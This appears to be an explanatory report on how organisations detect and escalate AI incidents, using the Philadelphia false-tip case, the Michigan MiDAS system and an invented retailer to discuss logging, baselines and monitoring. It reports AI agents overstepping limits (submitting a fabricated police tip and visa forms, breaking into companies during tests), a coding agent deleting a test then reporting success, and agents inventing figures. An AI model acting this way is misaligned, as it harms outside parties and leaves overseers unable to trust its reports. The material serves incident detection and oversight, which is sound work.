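# How organisations notice AI incidents in production, and why many go unreported

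## What an AI incident is and where it gets lost

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes harm or breaches a limit that its operator has set. Examples include a chatbot promising a customer money the company does not owe, or a software agent submitting a form without authority to do so. The company that builds an AI system (the developer) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer) can learn about incidents by measuring the system's behaviour while it runs, collecting complaints, and asking staff to report anything odd. All of these methods can fail, and an incident can go on for weeks before anyone responsible knows of it. Sometimes a junior employee knows about the incident while the people who could stop it do not.

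Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia Police Department web form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had given the model the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one of those pages carried the form. The model's instructions barred logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and anything destructive, but did not bar submitting forms.

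Anthropic and the police each had a copy of the tip for ten weeks without knowing it. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and that it had never reached an investigator.

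The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, a phrase that combines delays with different causes. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) counts at least three clocks in the episode. An organisation that wants to do better has reason to time three intervals separately: from occurrence to detection, from detection to an internal decision, and from that decision to notification of the people affected. Detection took 72 days. The internal decision and the notification together took nine, and the public dates don't show how long each took. In a note quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic says it notified the police on 8 October, a day later than the police say, and "as soon as our technical review was complete". If so, the review probably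 took up most of those nine days. With a faster review, the police would have known about a week sooner, and with faster detection they could have known ten weeks sooner.

Anthropic disclosed the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). As the title indicates, it arose in the company's own testing and internal use, not in a customer product. This limits what the case can show about systems in daily service. A developer running a test can keep full logs and search them months later, while a deployer may hold much less. But a test has no customers to complain when something goes wrong.

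### Incidents, near misses and hazards

Whether the Philadelphia tip was an incident depends on the definition. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, has developed shared definitions so that operators and policymakers in different countries can learn from the same cases, as its *AI Incidents* explains. Broadly, an incident occurs when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The tip misled no investigator, and Anthropic describes the real-world impact of this whole group of cases as "minimal", so under these definitions the tip looks more like a hazard.

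In October 2026, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary guidance that uses a different test. It is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal by taking actions with software tools. (The agencies use the current administration's term, "super intelligence", for these systems.) The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), defines a "control incident" as an occurrence in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit rules, or the safeguards, by which its operator defines the task or keeps humans in oversight. An occurrence can meet this definition even if it harms nobody outside the organisation.

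The agencies contrast this with a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without instruction. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or contacts outsiders without permission has caused a control incident even if no system was broken into.

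Hoefer gives a clear example from the same set of Anthropic disclosures. Anthropic had given a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill out. The copy didn't load, so the model looked for the real form, found it on a State Department site and sent it from there. It did this 20 times in May and August, each time with an incomplete visa application, and the department processed none of them. The model had left the practice environment that defined its task, although it hacked nothing and there was little harm.

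The homicide tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on web pages and had not forbidden it to use forms, so the model arguably stayed within its instructions. But a rule against deceiving the police was probably implicit, and the agencies' wording covers implicit rules. Still, if an operator has to argue about implicit rules afterwards, it set the limit too vaguely to monitor.

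Neither test is enough alone for an organisation running AI in production. The harm test misses breaches that hurt nobody. The control test misses actions directed by an attacker, which the agencies do not count. An attacker can direct a model through prompt injection, for instance, by hiding instructions in text that the model will read. But if a stranger tricks an assistant into leaking an address, the organisation that deployed it still has an incident. This is why the definition at the start of this section includes either harm or the breach of a limit. Laws define "serious" incidents more narrowly, and those definitions determine what an organisation must report to an authority.

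A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but could foreseeably have done so. The agencies define a control near-miss in much the same way. A near miss is always an event, whereas a hazard can also be a standing condition, such as an outdated policy document in a chatbot's reference files. Hoefer argues for recording near misses because a collection of them shows what repeatedly comes close to failing, rather than the single failure an accident reveals.

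In an invented example, a retailer's AI assistant answers customers' questions in 20,000 conversations a day. After an update, it wrongly promises a refund in 1 of every 2,000 conversations, or ten a day. Releasing the update without testing any refund questions would be a hazard. If a filter stops a wrong promise before the customer sees it, that is a near miss. Once customers receive the promises, the retailer has an incident, and it is sensible to treat all the wrong promises since the update as one incident with a start date. The time to detect runs from that date until the retailer recognises the problem. If that took as long as it did in the Philadelphia case, 720 customers would have received a false promise.

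### Why AI faults are quiet

When much software fails, a program crashes or a page returns an error code, and a general-purpose monitoring tool raises an alarm. The retailer's assistant, however, answers in the usual time and in fluent sentences, and every technical measure of the service stays normal. The same was true of the police website, which received a form and stored it. A safeguard can also stop working without any visible effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* concerns such a failure. A chat without a filter looks normal to the person typing unless the filter would have intervened.

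Conventional software also has silent bugs, but they tend to repeat, so an engineer who receives a complaint can usually enter the same input and see the same wrong output. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and most products choose among them partly at random, so two identical requests can produce different answers. Suppose a customer complains about a promised refund and a support engineer puts the same question to the assistant 20 times. If each attempt has the same 1-in-2,000 chance of producing the fault, all 20 answers will be correct about 99 times in 100, and the engineer would reasonably conclude that the customer had misread something. NIST, NSA and CISA cite this "nondeterministic nature" of agents, along with their ability to act on their own, as a reason why established cybersecurity practice does not cover the problem.

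Incidents also go unnoticed because a wrong answer can read like a right one. The model's message to the Philadelphia police claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street, but the web page contained no description of a perpetrator. A reader comparing the message with the page might have caught this, but on its own the sentence reads like something a hesitant witness would write. Coding agents also make false claims that look credible. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote or changed software. In one session, an agent updating a set of automated tests could not convert one of them, deleted it, and then reported the tests as converted. Anyone who read only the summary would have thought the job was finished. At a rate of 2%, a user could read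 dozens of honest summaries and stop checking before a false one appeared.

Checking an AI's output also requires evidence, which often arrives late. A customer who expects a refund may check their card statement a month later, or forget. A bank that uses a model to predict which borrowers will default must wait years to find out whether the predictions were right, and it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The Philadelphia model left the name and contact fields empty, so an investigator who had received the tip could not have called anyone to verify it.

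When an organisation misses an incident, outsiders cannot report it if they missed it too. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real companies during security tests. The earliest intrusion it then knew of dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the companies had been aware of any of them, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Anthropic found the intrusions by reviewing old test transcripts, and it later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

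### Six links, and what they lose

Six things have to happen for an organisation to respond to a wrong output. The system has to record the event. A monitoring tool or a person has to detect that something is wrong. The signal (any trace of possible trouble, such as a log entry, an alert, a complaint or a colleague's remark) then has to reach whoever assesses possible incidents. The assessor has to recognise it as an incident and judge its severity correctly. The case has to go up to someone with authority, and that person has to act.

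An incident is lost if any one of these links fails, so the losses compound. The table follows 1,000 incidents through the first five links, using invented probabilities. Each probability applies only to the incidents that got through the earlier links.

| Link | What has to happen | Probability (invented) | Incidents left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The system keeps a trace of the event | 0.9 | 900 |
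| Detected | A tool or a person notices something wrong | 0.6 | 540 |
| Reported | The signal reaches an assessor | 1 | 540 |
| Judged correctly | The assessor sees an incident and its severity | 0.5 | 270 |
| Escalated | The case reaches someone with authority to act | 0.7 | 189 |

About 19% of incidents reach a decision-maker, although each link passes on at least half of the incidents that reach it. The figure in the third row is 1 because it describes an organisation whose monitoring tool opens a case automatically, so nobody has to decide whether to speak up. Where detection depends on staff, that figure would be lower, and so would every figure below it.

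The multiplication also shows which improvements would help most. Raising detection from 0.6 to 0.9, an expensive improvement, lifts the final share from 19% to 28%. Raising judgement from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts it to 34%. Perfect record-keeping, with everything else unchanged, lifts it only to 21%. An organisation that has never measured its links does not know which improvement would help it most, and may well spend its money on the one that is easiest to buy.

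Some incidents reach a decision-maker from outside this chain, through a journalist or a lawyer's letter. If such a route independently brought in one incident in ten, the share in the example would rise from 19% to 27%. Repetition can also help. Suppose each of the retailer's false promises had a 1% chance of reaching someone with authority. At ten promises a day, the first would get through after about ten days on average. But this assumes that each promise has an independent chance, and in practice the same obstacle often blocks them all. If the support team habitually blames refund disputes on customers' misunderstandings, it will dismiss later complaints for the same reason as the first.

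Nobody can fill in the table with industry-wide figures, because incidents lost at the early links are never counted. The OECD tracks incidents through the press because organisations do not disclose many of them, and it considers the published ones likely to be a small subset of the total. It also reports exponential growth in published incidents, which could mean more incidents, more reporting, or both.

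### No monitoring, or no escalation path

Most losses in the chain happen because the organisation has no monitoring, so it doesn't notice the incident, or has no escalation path, so junior staff notice it but the case goes no further. An escalation path sets out the named people, triggers and time limits for getting a case to those who can act.

When an organisation lacks monitoring, its incident register is empty and the service is up. Managers cannot tell this apart from a system that works well, so they tend to treat it as evidence of safety. They then learn of a problem, if at all, from someone outside. The Next Web describes a case at Anthropic that involved people misusing access, and so was not an AI incident in the sense used here, but its timing fits the pattern closely. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used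 the models for work outside their assignments. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip arrived in April 2026. Anthropic evidently knew how to respond, since it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

An organisation with no escalation path can still feel busy, because people run checks, raise flags and discuss them, and everyone has done their own part. An example from outside AI is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the US agency that oversees the Medicaid programme for people on low incomes. It checked the accuracy of financial reports about private Medicaid plans and flagged 57 reports from 16 states as potentially wrong. It then did nothing about them because it had no written procedure for following up, according to an inspector general's findings in Bureaucracy Times' *CMS Found Possible Errors in Medicaid Financial Data* (2026).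 The results of the checks also did not reach the officials who review the rates that Medicaid pays such plans.

One can usually tell a failure of detection from a failure of reporting by finding out when someone in the organisation first knew. In a letter to Anthropic about the break-ins during security tests, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked nearly the same question. It asked whether anyone observed anomalous activity before 23 July, such as unexpected outbound network traffic, whether anyone collected the network logs, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. If somebody saw the traffic in May, the failure was in reporting or escalation. If the logs existed but nobody read them, the failure was in monitoring. If there were no logs, the incident was lost at the first step and could not be recovered. In the Philadelphia case, the logs existed and, according to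 the public account, nobody at Anthropic knew before 28 September, so it was a failure of detection.

The retailer could suffer either one. In one version, nobody checks what the assistant tells customers about refunds, and it makes 420 false promises over six weeks before an accountant asks why goodwill payments have gone up. In another, a support worker writes "bot told her she'd get her money back" in a ticket on the third day, pays the customer and closes the ticket. Five colleagues do the same that week. An automatic alert would have helped the retailer in the first version, but in the second it would only have added another ticket for someone to close.

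## Before launch: expected behaviour, ownership and records

If a retailer's AI assistant promises a customer a refund, a support worker can't tell whether the promise is a fault unless she knows what the assistant is allowed to promise. If nobody has written that down, she has to guess, and the easiest guess is that the promise was correct. It is best to write this down before launch, because afterwards staff get used to how the system usually behaves and start to judge its outputs by that.

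### Michigan's MiDAS system, 2013 to 2015

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. The agency was short of money. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor had found it may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

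The December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system applied fixed rules, called logic trees, that the agency had written. When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If the claimant didn't answer, the rules required a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even from people who also indicated that they had not given false information on purpose. MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. It then demanded the money back with a penalty, and if the claimant didn't pay, the state took tax refunds and wages. The agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty from one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, because she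 had not answered a questionnaire that she says she never saw.

MiDAS's error rate depends on which cases are counted. The best-known figure, 93%, comes from a first state review that covered only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The agency later reviewed all 62,784 unappealed fraud penalties from the period. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The 85% is the better figure for the automated decisions. Staff applied the same logic trees, so the 44% reversal rate is a reason not to rely on a human check alone.

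In most of the reversed cases, the agency says, the claimant had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. So MiDAS often found a real overpayment but wrongly labelled it fraud, and it had no programming that could establish intent. It could also be wrong about the overpayment itself. If an employer reported wages by the quarter, the system could spread them evenly over the weeks, so that someone who had earned the money before losing their job appeared to have worked while claiming benefits. One claimant's notice recorded wages of exactly $733.45 in every week for about three months.

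Reviewing 20 of the automated findings at random would have exposed this. If 85% of all the findings were wrong, about 17 of those 20 would have been wrong. Appeal results were also available. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) describes a February 2016 report by the state's Auditor General, which found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, against 21% of the agency's other decisions. People who appeal are not a random sample, and the other 92% included cases that judges dismissed, modified or sent back, but a figure that low was reason enough to look further.

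The court record suggests several reasons why nobody had measured the error rate sooner. The agency had asked for the wrong thing. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, its tender called for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". A consultancy, CSG, checked that the project kept to its schedule and budget and had the functions the agency wanted, and on those measures MiDAS worked. Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, testified that she knew of no "issues" and that "it did what we thought it was to do".

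Responsibility was also split. The agency wrote the rules, a software company called FAST coded them, one team at the agency handled fraud decisions and another collected the money. The head of the collection unit testified that judging whether a finding was right was not her unit's job. When claimants rang to dispute one, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service. Stephen Geskey, who ran the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded". CSG had advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's decisions, which it did not do. Geskey and the project's leader did look into a complaint that the agency treated all overpayments as fraud, and concluded that it did not. (The court was deciding whether the case could go to trial, so it read disputed evidence in the claimants' favour.)

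Revenue from fraud penalties may have discouraged people from looking for problems. According to Michigan Public, the fund that received the penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. A state short of revenue could easily have mistaken a rising number of fraud findings for success.

Moffet-Massey had the automatic decisions switched off in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In November, the US Department of Labor formally found that the automatic decisions had broken federal rules, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. The state refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 residents and was still looking for about 500 others in 2019,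 according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). Some claimants had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. Carr reports that a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 claimants in January 2024. The federal lawsuit against individual supervisors failed because, as Chief Judge Sutton (2023) held for the appeals court, the remaining claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

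### List every system

Preparation starts with a list of the AI systems in use, because an organisation can't monitor a system it doesn't know about. Besides the products it bought or built as AI, those systems can include AI features that suppliers add to existing software, sometimes in a routine update, and chatbots that staff use on their own accounts.

That last problem came up when NIST asked practitioners why monitoring is hard. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people from a NIST consortium. (Those counts add up to 216, but the report gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and passages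 from the papers into themes, a method that can show which difficulties practitioners run into but not how common each one is. One participant described the problem of "not knowing who's using what systems where", including on personal devices.

Purchase records, expense claims and company login records will show many of the AI tools that staff use. They won't show a support worker pasting complaints into a chatbot on her phone and sending customers the replies it drafts. Those replies can also promise refunds, and the retailer has no record of how they were written. The only practical way to find out about this use is to ask staff, who will answer honestly only if they won't get into trouble for it. The retailer can then offer an approved tool that keeps logs, which will probably work better than a ban.

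The list needs to include each system's purpose, its supplier, the data it can read, the actions it can take and the name of its owner. That may be enough for a tool that only suggests wording for internal emails. A system that talks to customers, spends money or makes decisions about people also needs a specification.

### State what the system may and must not do

Rao and colleagues found no agreed standard for what to monitor, partly because the right measures depend on the use. They offer six categories that can serve as a checklist for a specification. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, which for the retailer includes giving correct refund answers. Operational monitoring covers the infrastructure, such as response times and outages. Human factors monitoring looks at how people and the system interact, for example whether customers understand that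 they are talking to a machine. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring covers laws and rules, such as consumer law. Monitoring for large-scale impacts looks for effects spread across many people, which no single conversation would reveal. Practitioners at the workshops discussed human factors more, and security less, than the papers did. A company that takes its checklist from the research literature may therefore give too little attention to how customers interact with the system.

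A specification has to cover both actions and words, which need different kinds of rule. A system acts through a limited set of software tools, so an organisation can list what is permitted and block everything else. Anthropic's instructions to the model that sent the false homicide tip instead listed what was prohibited, and the list did not mention forms. A rule allowing the model to read pages but send nothing would have covered forms even if nobody had thought of them.

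Nobody can list every sentence an assistant may say, but it helps to tie the important ones to a record. The rule "The assistant must not make misleading promises about refunds" is hard to apply because reasonable people can disagree about what misleads. If the rule is instead "The assistant may say that a refund is coming only if the order system has returned an approval number", a support worker can check it in seconds. MiDAS needed a similar rule for intent, such as one stating what evidence a fraud finding must rest on. Geskey testified that he had asked for almost exactly that.

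### Measure what is normal

A baseline is the measured normal level of a behaviour. Without one, people can't tell whether ten wrong promises a day is new. Rao and colleagues list setting baselines, and setting the thresholds at which a deviation should lead to action, as gaps in current practice. They also report a shortage of reliable correct answers to compare outputs with.

The choice of measure matters as much as having one. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The model passed the usual test of how well it ranks patients by risk. Then an oversight committee asked how often its high-risk flags were right, and the answer was less than half the time. Both results can be true at once. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients return, and the model flags 140 of them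 but also 240 of the 800 who don't. It ranks patients far better than chance, yet 63% of its flags are wrong, and nurses will soon learn to ignore them.

Rare faults are also easy to miss in a small sample. If staff read a number of randomly chosen conversations and find no fault, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below three divided by that number. The retailer's staff might read 300 conversations and find nothing wrong, but the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, or 200 false promises a day. To show that it is below 1 in 2,000, they would have to read 6,000 conversations and find no faults.

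They can get the same evidence with much less reading if they choose the right conversations. Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 daily conversations concern refunds. All ten wrong promises are in that group, so the rate there is 1 in 100, and finding no wrong promises in 300 refund conversations is as strong evidence as finding none in 6,000 mixed ones. Reading 300 conversations at a minute each takes five hours. The organisation then has to repeat the measurement whenever it changes the system, and can leave continuous monitoring to automatic alarms.

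### Name an owner

Participants at the NIST workshops asked "Who should do monitoring?" and "Who's responsible for remediating incidents?", and Rao and colleagues list both as open questions. Both were still open in November 2026, when NIST published IR 8621, a report on a workshop attended by more than 400 people that May. The report's topics for future work include clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026; "SI" stands for super intelligence). NIST plans recommendations on responding to misuse and malfunction, but according to its slides for the workshop, *AI Incident Management*, these will focus particularly on harm to national security and public safety. A retailer with a refund problem would be unwise to wait for them. It has to agree with its supplier, by contract, which problems each of them monitors and who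 must notify whom.

Some health systems assign each model to a clinician who understands the setting, a data scientist who can interpret the measurements and an IT specialist who runs the infrastructure. IHI describes this arrangement favourably, and it combines knowledge that one person seldom has. But MiDAS also had many capable people around it, each doing part of the job, so it is safer to make one of the three the owner, with the authority to switch the system off without asking anyone, and to name a deputy for holidays.

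The owner also needs a reason to look for incidents. Workshop participants cited a "lack of incentives to report incidents" and pressure to move fast. They said some organisations avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that customers may not want to pay for it as an extra feature. These are opinions from a self-selected group, but they are consistent with what happened in Michigan. If the retailer judges the assistant's owner by how many conversations end without a human agent, each wrong promise that pleases a customer improves the owner's figures. If the same review also included the number of wrong promises found and corrected, finding them would at least not count against the owner.

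### Decide what to log

Engineers often can't reproduce a language model's fault, so the log may be the only evidence of what happened. The fields below are enough to reconstruct most outputs, and each helps confirm or rule out a cause.

| Field | What it shows about a wrong refund promise |
|---|---|
| Time, conversation number and order number | Which payment and complaint records belong to it |
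| Model name and exact version | Whether the supplier had changed the model |
| Version of the prompt (the standing instructions) and settings | Whether the retailer's own edit caused the fault |
| The customer's input, including earlier messages | Whether the question was unusual, or contained a planted instruction |
| Retrieved documents, with their versions | Whether the assistant drew on an outdated returns policy |
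| Tool calls and their results | Whether the order system approved the refund |
| Output before and after any filter | Whether the promise reached the customer |
| The person or program behind each decision | Whether anyone reviewed it |
| Later human correction | What a support worker changed, and why |

The field for who made each decision is easy to leave out, but MiDAS shows why it is useful. Its case files marked every step the computer took by itself with the word "batch". Years later, an agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of a claimant, Kristen Mendyk. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the decisive steps were marked "batch" and had followed each other within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Without that label, the court would have had much less evidence to weigh against the agency's account.

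Complete logs are of little use if nobody can join them up. The AI supplier may hold the retailer's conversations, while refunds are recorded in a payment system and complaints in a ticketing tool. Rao and colleagues report that logging across scattered infrastructure is a barrier to monitoring. The simplest remedy is to record the conversation number with each refund and complaint, so that an analyst can match the three records in minutes. It is usually impossible to add the number after an incident.

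### Privacy, retention and the supplier's side

Full logs contain whatever customers type, including addresses, health problems and other people's names. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to review logs without invading users' privacy, and Rao and colleagues found no general answer. Removing names doesn't fully protect people, since times and details of activity can still identify them. Software that looks for personal data also misses a lot. In one study cited by Rao and colleagues, such detectors mostly failed to catch sensitive topics in people's chats with language models.

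The organisation still needs to keep some text, because nobody can investigate a wrong sentence without seeing it. A workable compromise is to mask card numbers and passwords on entry, restrict access to the full text to a few named people, record each time they open it, and delete it on a fixed date. The other fields, such as versions and tool calls, usually reveal less about the customer, so the organisation can keep them longer.

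The deletion date should depend on how late evidence of a fault can arrive. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip in its logs after 72 days, so a 30-day limit would have erased it. The retailer's customers have 60 days to return goods, and allowing a month for the card statement and another for the complaint brings the total to 120 days. Storage is a minor cost for a text assistant. Even at 100 kilobytes per conversation, 120 days come to 240 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. People's time costs far more, and so does monitoring agents that work through long tasks.

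The retailer's logs also cannot record everything, because a deployer normally sees only what goes into a supplier's model and what comes out, not the training data or the model's internal workings. It may not learn that the model has changed until its behaviour shifts. The supplier may not know how customers use its model unless a deployer tells it. To narrow these gaps, the retailer can contract for a fixed model version, notice of changes and access to any logs the supplier holds. It can also ask the assistant the same few hundred test questions every week and compare the answers, which may reveal an unannounced change.

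### The retailer's one-page specification

The page below collects these decisions for the invented retailer. It avoids technical language where possible because support workers and whoever is on duty at the weekend need it most.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and purpose | Customer assistant on the website and app; answers questions about orders, delivery and returns |
| Owner | Head of customer service; deputy: support manager. Either may switch off refund answers, or the whole assistant, without asking anyone |
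| May do | Explain the returns policy, look up a logged-in customer's order, open a return, pass the customer to a person |
| May promise a refund | Only when the order system has returned an approval number for that order and amount |
| Must not do | Offer goodwill payments or discounts, change payment details, claim to be human |
| When no rule fits | Pass the customer to a person |
| Baseline | 20,000 conversations a day, 1,000 of them about refunds; staff read 600 refund conversations and found no wrong promise |
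| Tolerance | One confirmed wrong promise: tell the owner the same day. More than five in a day: owner switches off refund answers |
| Log | All nine fields, with card numbers masked |
| Retention | Full text 120 days, other fields two years; no deletion while an investigation is open |
| Supplier | Fixed model version, 14 days' notice of changes, a named contact for incidents |
| Measure again | Before any change to the model, prompt, tools or returns policy, and every six months |

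The tolerance is five wrong promises a day because the 600 baseline conversations contained none, so the true rate is probably below 1 in 200, or fewer than five a day. More than that would suggest that something has changed. Even one confirmed wrong promise goes to the owner, because support workers will notice only some of them. The organisation needs separate rules for judging how severe an incident is and deciding who else must be told.

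If this page had been in force, the retailer would have had to read another 600 refund conversations, produced with the updated assistant, before releasing the update. At a fault rate of 1 in 100, they would have contained six wrong promises on average, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 400. These figures assume that test conversations resemble real ones, which they never do entirely because customers ask things that testers don't think of. The retailer should therefore also read a sample of real conversations in the first days after release. With the page, the support worker who wrote "bot told her she'd get her money back" could have seen from the missing approval number on the order that the assistant had broken a rule, and she would have known whom to tell.

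## Finding unexpected outputs automatically

Suppose the retailer has released its update, and the assistant now makes ten false promises a day in 20,000 conversations. Ordinary monitoring software won't show them. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the systems that run language models, calls such failures "silent". To find them, an organisation has to examine the outputs. It can apply fixed rules, repeat test questions, look for drift, chart the number of complaints, have people read a random sample, or have another language model grade every output.

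### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a test that a program applies to every output, such as "no reply contains a full card number". To apply the retailer's rule about refund promises, a program can pick out every reply with "refund" near words such as "on its way", look up the order, and raise an alert if it has no approval number. This costs almost nothing per conversation, and the reader can see from each alert exactly what is wrong. But the program misses wordings that its author didn't think of, such as "you'll have the money by Friday", and it finds only the kinds of fault that somebody expected.

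Agents also need rules for the data they receive. An agent usually gets data through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Suppose the retailer's assistant searches for orders marked "returned", but the order system uses "return_received". The system may send back an empty list with a success code, and the assistant will tell the customer that no return exists. In *SilentProbe*, Li and Guo (2026) sent 219 altered requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors to see how often this happens. Services returned an error in all 111 cases where their limits were given in a form that a program can check, such as a list of permitted values, but failed without returning an error in 44 of the 61 cases where the limits were given only in prose.

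Li and Guo then gave twelve language models ordinary tasks that used these services. The models noticed the silent failures in 12% of cases and never repaired one. In 41% of cases they told the user something did not exist when it did, and in 12% they invented a figure. Moving the permitted values into the machine-readable specification cut the failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89.

Warning the model and leaving the decision to it is less effective. In the experiments in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), many agents mentioned a warning about a suspect result but used the result anyway. After a warning, 70.1% of their answers were wrong. A short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, but only enforcement by the surrounding software worked reliably for every model. The retailer's rule should therefore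 hold back an unapproved promise instead of reminding the assistant about approval numbers.

### Repeated test questions

Asking the assistant the same test questions repeatedly can reveal an unannounced change of model. It can also find rare faults if there are enough questions and the retailer knows the correct answers. If the retailer asks 50 refund questions a night, and each has a 1-in-100 chance of producing a false promise, it has a 97% chance of seeing at least one within a week. But this assumes that the test questions provoke the fault as often as real ones do. If the fault appears only when a customer mentions a damaged parcel, and no test question mentions one, the test will never find it.

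In 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively agreeable. According to The Decoder, neither the company's usual evaluations nor its small user trials revealed the problem. Some experts had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive friendliness. In 2026, the company's pre-deployment tests also missed failures in a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that these new kinds of failure appeared during limited internal use. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began to monitor the model's whole sequence of actions.

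### Three faults in Claude, August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that made the company's Claude models worse for weeks without its tests detecting the decline. On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 25 August, a wrong setting made some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code. At about the same time, a change to the code that selects each next fragment of text exposed a compiler bug, so the system sometimes discarded the most probable fragment. Engineers had removed a workaround from December 2024 that was hiding this bug, because they thought they had fixed the cause.

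On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, the distribution of requests among servers, made the routing error much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people using the programming tool Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. Some had many messages misrouted because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and reversed the other changes between 2 and 12 September.

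The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches an acceptable answer. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance. In an invented example, a test has 500 questions, and correctly routed requests get 90% of them right while misrouted requests get 70%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points, but chance alone moves it by about 1.3 points from one run to the next. Repeating the test would reduce this noise only slowly. Comparing the servers with each other would work much better, because a 20-point gap shows up after about 100 questions on each, but the log must record which server produced each reply.

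Users began complaining in early August, before the tests detected the problem, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

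Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Engineers had limited access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault. Anthropic planned more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation on the live systems, and tools for investigating users' feedback without weakening privacy. It also added a test for unexpected characters, a fixed rule that would have found the second fault quickly if it had existed in August.

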